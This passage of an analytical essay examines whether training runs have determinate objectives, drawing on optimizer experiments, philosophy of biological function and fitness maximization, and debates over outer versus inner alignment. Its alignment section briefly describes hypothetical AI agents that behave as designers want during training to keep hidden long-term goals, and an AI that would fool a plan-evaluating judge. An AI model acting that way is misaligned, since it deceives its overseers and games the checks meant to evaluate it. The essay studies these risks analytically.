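| Transformer with 235 million parameters, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same transformer, trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst representations, because it contains only the probabilities and none of the intermediate features that a trained network might use to compute them. So the pre-training loss doesn't determine how useful a model's representations are.

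The comparison between the two transformers is weaker evidence about implicit bias because the second transformer's stated loss had an extra term. A cleaner test used the same loss function throughout and continued training after the loss had levelled off. Accuracy on later tasks still rose, by 1.6 points on one artificial dataset and 4.0 on another, while the total curvature of the loss fell.

Liu and colleagues prove that SGD can produce this fall in curvature. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word with certainty, so its minibatch gradients still vary, and this noise slowly moves the parameters along the set of minima towards flatter ones. Their experiments, however, used AdamW. They also used simplified datasets because nobody could reach the lowest possible loss on real text.

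### Muon and AdamW on real text

More recent experiments compare models pre-trained on real text with different optimizers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes two models with 561 million parameters, one pre-trained with Muon and the other with Adam, and tuned to have similar benchmark scores. Each did better after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) with the optimizer used to pre-train it. For the Adam model, switching to Muon raised the final score from 0.710 to 0.719, where lower is better. The difference is small, but it suggests that the pre-training optimizer affects the model in ways that benchmark scores don't measure.

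*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares the optimizers Muon and AdamW across nearly 600 pre-training runs, with models of 30 million to 600 million parameters. The models were then fine-tuned on four datasets to measure how well they learned the new task and how much they forgot of the original text. Muon consistently gave a lower pre-training loss, but with enough pre-training data, AdamW gave a better combination of learning and forgetting. On a dataset of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pre-training tokens per parameter for the smallest models and only 10 for the largest.

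Muon reached a lower pre-training loss here, so the difference in loss can't explain AdamW's later advantage. Tuning is also a less likely explanation than in the earlier experiments, because Li and colleagues searched widely over settings, and the reversal remained when they chose the pre-training settings that worked best after fine-tuning.

They explain the reversal by how easily fine-tuning can upset a model's predictions. They measure this as the gap between the correct token's score and the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. With a standard deviation of 5, the ratio would be 2, and a disturbance would be more likely to lift a wrong token above the correct one. Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio than those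 trained with AdamW when there was little data, but a lower one when there was more. Li and colleagues prove a similar trend for a single training step of a simple memory model, using plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

Other studies disagree about how much it matters whether fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pre-training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that using the same one causes less forgetting. In its experiments with GPT-2, Muon began well ahead of AdamW but was about level with it after fine-tuning on mathematics and code. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) finds little evidence that a mismatch harms final performance. At 1.2 billion parameters, using more Muon during fine-tuning generally helped, whichever optimizer had been used in pre-training. Muon was also competitive for fine-tuning open models of up to 14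 billion parameters that had been pre-trained with AdamW.

This last result is evidence against a special benefit from matching the two optimizers. The pre-training optimizer still matters, though, because according to the same paper, each stage's optimizer has a separate effect on the final model.

### What this means for the competing views

The strongest support for the stated-loss view comes from the replacement experiment, where most of the missing accuracy came back once full-batch training lowered the loss properly. The Muon results don't refute the view as it applies to pre-training, because Muon did lower the stated loss further. But they show that the model with the lower loss can be worse after fine-tuning. This supports the view that the objective is what practitioners want, since a team that wants a good fine-tuned model would have reason to choose the optimizer with the higher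 pre-training loss.

The best support for the unstated-loss view comes from the last stages of the same replacement experiment, because theorists had derived the penalty before Geiping and colleagues used it. The view has no comparable success with Muon and AdamW. The ratio that Li and colleagues measure describes the finished models, and nobody has shown that either optimizer follows the gradient of that ratio.

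The experiments with random networks test the inference view directly, because guess-and-check draws from a posterior that gives no weight to networks with training errors. With 16 images, SGD's networks were clearly not typical draws from that posterior. The experiments with binary networks suggest that the mismatch shrinks with more data, but they used at most 600 images. None of these experiments tests the view that some training has no objective, because they don't involve the games or reinforcement learning updates that view relies on.

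The effects also differ too much in kind to combine into one estimate of how much the unstated part matters. In a well-tuned classifier with 50,000 images, minibatch noise added about 2 points of accuracy once other settings suited full-batch training. Gradient training added over 13 points compared with random guessing, but on a task with only 16 images, which was small enough for random guessing to solve.

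## Must a goal-pursuer have a determinate goal?

Several functions usually fit the same training run, and some runs follow no function at all. The conclusion that training has no goal follows only if a goal-pursuer needs a determinate goal, meaning that there is a fact about exactly which goal it has. But people's goals are often unclear too, and biologists still disagree about whether natural selection, also a mindless step-by-step process, maximizes anything.

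### Four ways a goal can be unclear

Suppose a dog digs beside a fence. It may want to get out, or it may want a bone buried there. We could find out which by moving the bone, so the dog's goal is determinate and we only lack evidence about it.

Sometimes no evidence could show whether an outcome would meet a goal. If a man wants a tall hedge, there may be no fact about whether a 1.7-metre hedge would satisfy him, because neither his thoughts nor the meaning of "tall" settles it.

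A goal can also leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose a woman does not prefer a career in law to one in music, or music to law. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £100 a year for either career would make her prefer it. If the extra money would not make her prefer either one, she is not indifferent, and her preferences leave the two careers unranked.

Goals can also change. A runner may start a marathon wanting to finish it and, by kilometre 30, want only to go home. She has a clear goal at each moment, but no single goal explains everything she does that day.

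Training can be unclear in all these ways. Two programs with different loss functions can produce identical runs, but we can usually tell them apart by reading the code, so this case is like the dog's. When neither the code nor any experiment would favour one description over another, the case is more like the hedge's. A process that converges without following a gradient may leave many states unranked, and in self-play the objective changes whenever the opponent does.

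### What is the frog's detector for?

The argument that goals must be determinate starts from the premise that anything with a goal must be able to fail. Otherwise, "goal" would just mean whatever happens. But whether something has failed depends on what its goal was. A chess player who gives away her queen has blundered if she wants to win, but not if she wants her young son to beat her. If there is no fact about which she wants, the question of whether she blundered has no answer.

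The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case that worried the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets seem to malfunction if their function is to find low oxygen, but they work perfectly if their function is to follow the local magnetic field.

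Most of the debate has been about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are mostly flies. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's detector is for flies or for small dark things, because snapping at either gets the frog the same meals. He contrasts natural selection with a gardener who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that sell best may also have the biggest roots, but the gardener is selecting for price because, unlike natural selection, she has a goal in mind.

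Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection for a trait depends on causation, which doesn't require a mind. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helps animals survive. We could check this by muffling the noise, or by stopping the pumping while keeping the noise. So there can be a fact about which trait natural selection favoured even when two traits always occur together.

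Sober's reply works for hearts, but the frog case is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that frogs with the detector did well both because it responded to small dark things and because those things were nutritious. Both facts were causes, so we can't choose between them by asking which was a cause.

Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal from the frog's detector and asks what had to be true for them to succeed in the past. Her answer is that there had to be food. Karen Neander instead asks what natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to. Her answer is something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value.

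| What the frog snaps at | If the detector is for food | If it is for small, dark, moving things |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| An airgun pellet flying past | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake |

Neander's account still allows for mistakes, because frogs with certain brain damage try to catch hands and even their own limbs. The two accounts disagree only about whether trying to catch the pellet is a mistake.

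*Darwin and Disjunction* offers another way to choose. It argues that a mental state counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that fields such as foraging theory depend on those descriptions. But a description's usefulness to biologists doesn't show that the frog has only one goal.

### Accepting more than one answer

Daniel Dennett sees no problem in leaving unsettled what the frog's signal means. David Papineau also accepts indeterminacy, but only for creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defends the idea that a mental state can really have several candidate meanings, with no single correct one. The candidates are still limited. The frog's signal might mean "food" or "small dark thing", but not that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon.

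If we apply this view to the table, snapping at a hand is a mistake because it is a mistake under both descriptions, but there is no fact about whether snapping at the pellet is one. The argument from failure therefore shows only that some outcomes must clearly count as failures for a goal-pursuer, not that every outcome must count as either a success or a failure.

Donald Davidson thought two interpretations of a person could fit everything she says and does equally well, if differences in the beliefs they assign to her offset differences in the meanings they assign to her words. He compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but the facts don't. The comparison works only if the two descriptions never differ on anything that matters. "Food" and "small dark thing" differ on whether a pellet counts, so they are not two scales for the same goal.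 The same is true of two loss functions that give identical runs but would lead to different results if we added a training example.

Gaps in a ranking are less of a problem. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the theory of rational choice still holds when some pairs of options can't be compared. Under suitable conditions, a function can still assign a higher number to whichever option the person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, and several functions can fit the same preferences while ordering the unranked pairs differently. Amartya Sen (1997) distinguished choosing the best option from choosing one that isn't worse than any other. A donkey that can't rank two haystacks has no best option, but it can still choose either one over starving.

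Because of such gaps, the woman with two possible careers could swap the job in law for the one in music, and later swap back to the same job in law at £100 less. She would end up worse off than she started, even though she never accepted a job that she ranked below the one she had. She could avoid this by remembering the jobs she has turned down, which a process without memory could not do.

### Goals as states that a process returns to

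Some accounts of goals don't require wants or rankings. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful when it is directed at some final condition. Their examples include a torpedo that steers by signals from its target. They deny that a clock's movement is purposeful, although people design clocks for a purpose, because the hands have no final position to reach.

Later versions of this idea test whether a process reaches the same end from many starting points and whether it gets back on course after a disturbance. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function passes both tests, but so does a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

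Ernest Nagel (1977) tried to exclude such cases by requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent. A body can lose water without its kidneys responding, but displacing a pendulum automatically creates the force that pulls it back. Gradient descent resembles the pendulum because the parameters and the data completely determine the update. However, a programmer can switch off the updates without changing the loss, while removing a pendulum's restoring force requires changing the pendulum or its surroundings.

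Daniel McShea (2012) proposes that goal-directed things move within a larger structure that guides them without controlling every movement. Differences in concentration guide a bacterium towards a patch of food in this way. McShea counts evolution as another example, and parameters moving across a loss landscape seem to fit the description too.

On these accounts, a goal is determinate if the end state is. But they also imply that goals are very common and that any end state counts as a goal, however bad it is.

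### Does natural selection maximize fitness?

Suppose organisms meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Points represent fitness, or reproductive success, and offspring behave like their parents.

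If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 3p on average and a defector gets 1 + 4p. A defector always gets 1 + p more, so the defectors' share always grows. The mean payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which falls as cooperators disappear.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
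| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Selection favours the more successful behaviour at every stage, yet it reduces the mean payoff from 3 to 1. The mean falls throughout, so noise or bad luck does not explain why selection fails to reach a maximum.

Natural selection can lower mean fitness without contradicting R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Under the theorem, the change in mean fitness due to changes in gene frequency equals a variance, which can't be negative. Birch explains in *Fitness maximization* that this is only part of the total change, because the theorem holds the average effects of genes fixed while their frequencies change. Suppose the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 49%. If the payoffs stayed at 1.5 and 3, the mean would rise by 0.015. But the payoffs also fall, which lowers the mean by about 0.035, so overall it drops by 0.02.

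Mean fitness can fall even when one organism's success doesn't depend on what others do. It reliably rises with a single gene, random mating and fixed differences in survival, but in 1964 Patrick Moran published a two-gene model in which it falls and evolution stops far from any fitness peak. He concluded that the usual picture of a population climbing a fitness landscape was wrong.

Sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness by breaking up successful combinations of genes. For example, suppose organisms carry one copy of each gene, and the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.6. If selection has left equal numbers of AB and ab, half of all random matings are between the two types. When the genes mix freely, half of the offspring of these matings have a bad combination, so a quarter of the next generation does, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.9.

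### Four meanings of "maximize"

Birch distinguishes four things people mean when they say that natural selection maximizes fitness. Two concern the average fitness of the population, and two concern whether individual organisms do as well as they can. Within each pair, one claim is about where evolution stops and the other is about the direction it moves.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows that selection can maximise a population's mean fitness under random mating while leaving most organisms without the fittest combination of genes. One copy of the sickle-cell version of a gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. Selection then brings the sickle-cell version to a stable 20% of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is 0.84 there, the highest that random mating allows, but only 32% of organisms have the fittest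 combination.

| Claim | Prisoner's dilemma | Sickle-cell gene |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution stops where mean fitness is highest (MAX-A) | False | True |
| Selection raises mean fitness (MAX-B) | False | True |
| Evolution stops where every organism does the best it can (MAX-C) | True | False |
| Selection moves the population towards such a point (MAX-D) | True | False |

In the prisoner's dilemma, "the best it can" means the best reply to what the others do. Defecting is always the best reply, even though everyone would do better if everyone cooperated.

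The biologist Alan Grafen defends the idea that organisms behave like maximizing agents. He proves that, in a wide range of models without mutation, every organism has the best available trait if and only if selection both has no expected effect on gene frequencies and would not favour any available trait. The sickle-cell population doesn't contradict this result because it meets only the first condition. Its gene frequencies have stopped changing, but selection still favours malaria resistance.

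However, a population in which every organism has one sickle-cell copy counts as an equilibrium by Grafen's definition, even though selection will start to change it as soon as the next generation is born. Grafen admits that there seems to be "an element of evasion" in how his result covers such cases. Birch now thinks we can read Grafen as defining equilibrium in a way that makes MAX-C true, but this leaves open whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria.

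Peter Hammerstein relies on mutation instead. He compares a population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop, since a new mutation might protect against malaria without causing anaemia. At the final stop, each organism's behaviour is a best reply to the others'. Birch points out that a population may never get there if mutations are too rare or its environment changes too fast.

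### Is the process itself an agent?

According to Wilson's review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that biologists can often justify treating organisms as agents, but that treating natural selection itself as one tends to cause confusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can predict an organism's behaviour by supposing that it wants as many points as possible, but we get the wrong prediction every time if we suppose that selection wants to maximise the population's points.

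Okasha holds that something is agent-like only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. Some plants fail this test because genes in their mitochondria stop them from producing pollen. This helps the genes, which are inherited only through seeds, but not the plant. Wilson objects that even human agents tolerate a good deal of conflict among their goals, so unity of purpose must come in degrees. If he is right, a process can have a goal without being perfectly consistent, but we need some way to say how much inconsistency is too much.

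Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks Okasha worries too much about whether organisms really are agents. A trait can have an optimum only relative to some agent's goal, and biologists use such optima to make testable predictions. He reads Fisher's theorem as identifying the agent (the individual organism) and its goal (its own fitness), without guaranteeing that the organism will achieve this goal. This is a good reason to talk as if organisms had goals, but it doesn't show that selection has one. Gardner also accepts that two agents can be equally good choices when they lead to the same predictions, so his standard doesn't always pick out one goal.

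Dennett goes further and treats natural selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", with beliefs and desires. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that her beliefs explain nothing, because she does whatever she "desires". This matters for the argument from failure, because we can say that a person who drinks poison wanted water if we can also say that she mistook one for the other. Without beliefs, selection can't make this kind of mistake. Fodor asks whether Mother Nature could intend to select for something and fail, and he clearly thinks the question is silly.

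The accounts based on returning to an end state don't need beliefs, but they have trouble with the prisoner's dilemma. If we add cooperators to a population of defectors, selection removes them, so by this standard the goal is universal defection. Selection can even lead a population to a point where fitness is lowest. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch describes populations that return to such a point after small displacements, but that any slightly different mutant can invade and split in two. Whether selection keeps the population there therefore depends on which disturbances we count.

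### Ties, spirals and circles

A training process with tied minima can have a determinate goal. In the smallest-norm example, every point on a line has zero loss. If we push the parameters off the line, gradient descent brings them back to it, but if we push them along the line, they stay where we put them. So the goal is to reach the line, not the particular point where training stopped. Because the points on the line have equal loss, they are tied rather than unranked. A run that diverges because its learning rate is too high clearly fails to reach the line.

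However, this goal requires very little, because training succeeds equally at every point on the line, even one that gives useless answers on new inputs.

A process that spirals in to a fixed point can also have a goal, even without a potential function, because the fixed point determines what counts as arriving. But it may be indeterminate which of two unfinished runs came closer. We can rank one state above another if the process leads from the second to the first. This leaves states on different paths unranked, so many functions fit the ranking, as in Aumann's theory.

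An engineer who accepts this kind of goal therefore can't always say how badly a run has failed. She can choose a measure of distance from the fixed point, but that measure reflects her purposes as well as the process. The fixed point may also be a bad outcome, as universal defection is.

Circling is harder to reconcile with having a goal. If a process leads from state P to Q and back to P, each state would have to be better than the other. Leaving some pairs of states unranked doesn't remove this contradiction. Natural selection can also circle. Suppose three inherited behaviours beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, with a win scoring 1 point above a common baseline and a loss 1 point below it. With infinitely small steps, the mix of behaviours circles forever, and the mean payoff never changes.

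In the two-player xy game, we could instead give each player its own goal. But the pair would then have no shared goal, so we couldn't explain where the pair goes by what "training" is trying to achieve.

A night watchman has the goal of going round his route, and if we lead him away from it, he goes back. The pair in the xy game also goes round, but if we push it onto a wider circle, it stays there. A heart that returns to its usual rhythm after a skipped beat is more like the watchman, so some repeating processes could have a goal of this kind. To give the pair such a goal, we would have to say that it aims to follow whichever circle it is on, and then no push could make it fail.

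## Whether the division into outer and inner alignment survives

The usual division of the alignment problem into outer and inner parts rests on the assumption that a training run has one objective. If several functions describe a run equally well, or none does, it is unclear what either part is about.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

The division comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches among options, such as plans or parameter settings, for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. It calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the network that the algorithm produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its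 objective the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the designers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things do equally well. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will skilfully go to the wrong places.

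Many networks have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally don't search either. Under their strict definition, a classifier that doesn't search can't have an inner alignment failure, however badly it does on new photographs.

They also describe the base objective in two ways: as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using" to choose among systems and, when they apply the division to machine learning, as the specified loss function. These are different functions in the earlier federated example with two clients. The stated loss is lowest at 5, which is what the designers want, but the updates follow a weighted sum that is lowest at 7.5. Outer alignment is therefore perfect if the base objective is the stated loss, but poor if it is the weighted sum.

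### A failure that fits both halves

A small version of the red-door example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a robot predicts the reward for reaching each object in view and goes to the object with the highest prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of four signals. Three, for a door's shape, handle and frame, each have a strength of 1 when a door is in view. The fourth has a strength of 2 when something red is in view. In training, the robot sees only red doors, which give a reward of 1, and grey walls, which produce no signal and give a reward of 0. The stated loss is the squared error of the predictions, and every weight starts at zero.

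Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the weight for red ends up at 2/7, twice as large as the others. Sign updates move all the weights by the same amount, so each ends up at 1/5. Both robots predict exactly 1 for a red door and 0 for a wall. They then encounter a blue door and a red box.

| Update rule | Training loss | Prediction for the blue door | Prediction for the red box | Where the robot goes |
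|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | The box |
| Sign updates | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | The door |

The designers wanted a robot that goes to doors. (It searches only among the objects in view, so calling its scoring rule a goal is generous, but the problem would be the same for a more capable agent.)

If the objective is the stated loss, the failure of the robot trained with gradient descent looks like an inner alignment failure. The correct answer for the red box is 0, so the robot's prediction of 0.57 would have a high loss, but nobody calculated that loss during training. In a discussion of the language model GPT-3, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, one participant accepts that there is "no fact of the matter" about what training signal a model received on data outside its training set, only about what signal it would have received. If the objective is only the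 loss on the training data, it is equally low for both robots, so it doesn't express the designers' preference for doors, and the failure is an outer one.

The failure also counts as outer misalignment if the training objective includes the update rule's bias toward certain solutions, which the loss doesn't state. Among all weights that fit the training data, gradient descent from zero finds those with the smallest sum of squares, while sign updates find those whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. The robot that goes to the box is then perfectly aligned with a bad training objective. A second team could use the same loss with sign updates and have good outer alignment.

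If the training run has no determinate objective, the robot's failure can't be classified as outer or inner misalignment, but the robot still goes to the wrong object.

Researchers classify such cases inconsistently. In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah describes giving two scenarios to a small group (more than ten) of full-time alignment researchers. Most called the first scenario outer misalignment and almost all called the second inner misalignment, even though the second only added information to the first. Shah concludes that sorting failures into inner and outer misalignment is misguided.

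Richard Ngo offers a clearer rule in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. A failure is outer if its main cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner if its main cause was the learner's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how it generalizes. The robot never received an incorrect reward, so its failure is inner by this rule. However, the team could have prevented it by using sign updates or by adding one blue door to the training data, after which no perfect fit could rely on colour. Blaming the inductive bias means treating the data as fixed, but a team could just as reasonably treat the update rule as fixed and blame the data.

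### Turner's case against the division

Alex Turner thinks the division is a mistake even where the line between outer and inner is clear. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action and doesn't specify what the agent will want. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the robot's routines for recognizing rubbish and putting it away. They strengthen thoughts about the button only if those thoughts were already influencing what the robot did. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect reward to be the main goal of most trained agents.

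Turner argues that training selects for anything that always comes with reward just as strongly as it selects for earning reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally, so the reward doesn't determine which of these the agent ends up wanting. Turner is replying to the objection that training selects agents for earning reward and so should produce agents that want reward.

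Turner also separates four things that people mean by "loss": the numbers that the computer calculates in training, the mathematical function behind those calculations, a function that supposedly represents a goal, and a quantity that a trained model wants to keep low. In the robot's case, the computer calculated errors for red doors and walls, and the mathematical function also has values for blue doors and red boxes. Two further questions are whether squared error "represents" the goal of reaching doors and whether the robot wants its errors to be small. Turner would stop describing losses as representing goals, but he accepts "wanting to minimize loss" as shorthand if the speaker explains what it means.

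His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* applies this to the strategy the division suggests, which is to write a loss that captures what we want and then make the AI care about nothing else. He thinks both steps are harder than the original problem.

The difficulty with the loss comes from trying to make the AI care about it. Suppose designers who want diamonds train an AI to want high scores from a judge that evaluates plans for making them. To this AI, a plan that fools the judge is as good as one that makes diamonds, whereas an AI that wanted diamonds would have no reason to fool the judge. The designers' approach therefore requires a judge with no exploitable flaws, and Turner doubts that anyone can build one for a real-world task.

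His argument against the other step, inner alignment, is that people don't work this way. The human brain has circuits that produce reward, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximize reward. Under this division, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure. If human values in general formed like this, solving inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced them.

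Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't her goal. By the same reasoning, the robot's designers should ask which data and update rule would produce a robot that goes to doors, rather than whether squared error matches their goal.

The dog example shows that a useful reward can differ from the designers' goal, but many such differences are harmful. When Gao and colleagues optimized language models against proxy rewards, the answers eventually got worse, and this didn't depend on the models having a high proxy score as their goal. The evidence from people is also limited, because it comes from one kind of brain, whose learning process differs from gradient descent. Some readers accept the chisel comparison but conclude, contrary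 to Turner, that designers have even less control over a model's values than the division suggests.

### Replies on behalf of reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his claim about reward to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which don't model the consequences of an agent's actions. Other algorithms plan for reward explicitly. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is rewarded for winning, and it chooses a move by searching through possible continuations for those most likely to end in a win.

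Turner himself discusses such a case, value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each value from those of the states that can follow. A large reward in a distant state gradually raises the value of every state on the way there, so the agent must eventually head towards it. Turner answers that this guarantee doesn't apply to agents in the real world, because they can't explore everything. He thereby defends his prediction about future agents, but concedes that whether reward is the target depends on the algorithm.

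Critics add that even REINFORCE can produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers and only the left one gives reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it even if the reward moves to the right lever after training. If the network instead receives a record of its recent rewards, and the reward sometimes moves during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It continues to do so after training, when its parameters no longer change.

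The example shows that the training algorithm alone doesn't determine what the network responds to, but it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. Pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task, so the task and the reward never conflict.

Another reply is that reward is a target for the researchers who design these methods, since they judge a method partly by how much reward its agents earn. Turner can accept this because it is a fact about people, not about trained agents. It would count against his prediction only if choosing methods by reward had made them more likely to produce agents that want reward, and that would need separate evidence.

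### Hubinger's later versions

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, has also changed how he describes the division. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he still defined outer alignment as matching human goals to the loss function. But Turner's essay quotes a later passage in which Hubinger calls one assumption behind the terms "our biggest mistake". The assumption was that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes it.

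Hubinger proposed training stories as a more general framework. In a training story, the designers state what kind of model they hope to get and why they expect training to produce it rather than another. An answer in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* applies the idea to GPT-3. It calls the title's question the wrong one and says that a training story removes the need to worry about what technically counts as the base objective.

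In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger keeps both terms without defining either by the loss. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. Under these definitions, the robot's failure is clearly one of generalization, whatever the training objective was, because its designers can easily tell a door from a box, so oversight is not the difficulty.

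At the time, Hubinger thought the hard part of outer alignment had not yet arrived, because people could still understand models' behavior by reviewing it. (Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports his view that overseeing smarter systems will be the crucial problem.) Inner alignment failures had already appeared, but in forms that were easy to detect.

He then discusses three things that training might select for. In early 2024, he estimated a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic problem from pre-training alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that favours misaligned personas, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world. By late 2025, he had lowered the pre-training estimate to 1–5%. These are his own judgments, but his reasoning is directly relevant to whether a reward function determines what training selects for.

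Suppose a language model could play either of two characters, a modest AI or a superintelligent one. A weak model plays the superintelligent character badly, so that character gets little reward and training favours the modest one. A stronger model may get more reward by playing the superintelligent character. The same reward function can therefore favour different characters as the model improves.

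Hubinger expects that enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, will produce agents with long-term goals of their own. Most such agents would have a reason to act as the designers want during training, to keep their goals. Once they do so, as with the robot, agents with different goals could earn the same outcome-based reward, so something other than that reward would determine which goal a given agent has.

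### Four repairs

Researchers could keep the division by choosing definitions for its terms. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. In its example, people feel they shouldn't have to tell a narrow AI not to kidnap anyone, so they leave it to the training process to prevent kidnapping. They expect the reward function to cover kidnapping for a general AI, which could consider it as a means to some end.

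If a team defines the objective as the stated loss, including its values on inputs never used in training, the robot's failure is an inner alignment failure. This makes the labels consistent, but "inner" then covers failures with very different remedies. A robot that relies on colour because of its update rule would be in the same category as an agent that hides its goals from its trainers. The federated run would fit neither category, because its stated loss matches what the designers want and its trained model, a single number, has no goal.

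Counting implicit bias as part of the objective would let the team treat both cases as outer failures. It would also, helpfully, make designers examine the whole training procedure before they start. But the bias is known exactly only for simple models like the robot's, and some update rules don't follow any function. This approach also risks making inner alignment true by definition, because a model can't depart from an objective that includes everything that determines which model training produces. Similarly, defining the objective as what practitioners want risks making outer alignment true by definition.

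A third category avoids both problems by separating what the designers wrote from what the procedure favours. The robotic hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball would remain an outer failure, because people rewarded the wrong thing. The robot that goes to red boxes would count as a failure of the procedure. But applying this category requires distinguishing what a procedure favours from what happened in one run. If 97 of 100 networks trained from different random starts went to red boxes, we would blame the procedure, but if only three did, we might blame chance. A developer who can afford to train only one large model can't make this comparison.

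The remaining option is to judge the trained model directly, as Turner recommends and as training stories allow.

| Repair | Robot that goes to the red box | Federated run that settles near 7.5, not 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the objective as the stated loss | Inner failure | Neither |
| Include implicit bias in the objective | Outer failure | Outer failure |
| Add a category for the procedure | Failure of the procedure | Failure of the procedure |
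| Judge the trained model directly | It goes to the wrong object | Its answer is off by about 2.5 |

Direct judgment gives the most useful description in both cases, and it works even if the training run had no determinate objective. But it is easy here only because we already know which test to run, since testing the two robots on red doors would not have revealed any difference between them.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing will not be enough for widely used, generally intelligent systems, because most current alignment methods affect behaviour indirectly. These methods change the training data, which changes the loss landscape that the training process moves across. That process produces an internal structure that determines how the model generalizes.

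They also describe a failure that could occur even with perfect outer alignment. Suppose the intended behaviour is the only one with the lowest possible loss but requires a model to learn many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a simple shortcut that works on most examples has a slightly higher loss. The free-energy formula of singular learning theory implies that Bayesian inference can favour the shortcut until there is enough data.

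Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' main evidence for a similar preference in SGD is a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues of transformers trained on a regression task. The transformers first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then settled on a more complex one based on memorizing the training problems. This supports the idea that training can temporarily prefer simple solutions, but it is not an example of a harmful shortcut, because the simple solution was the one that generalized.

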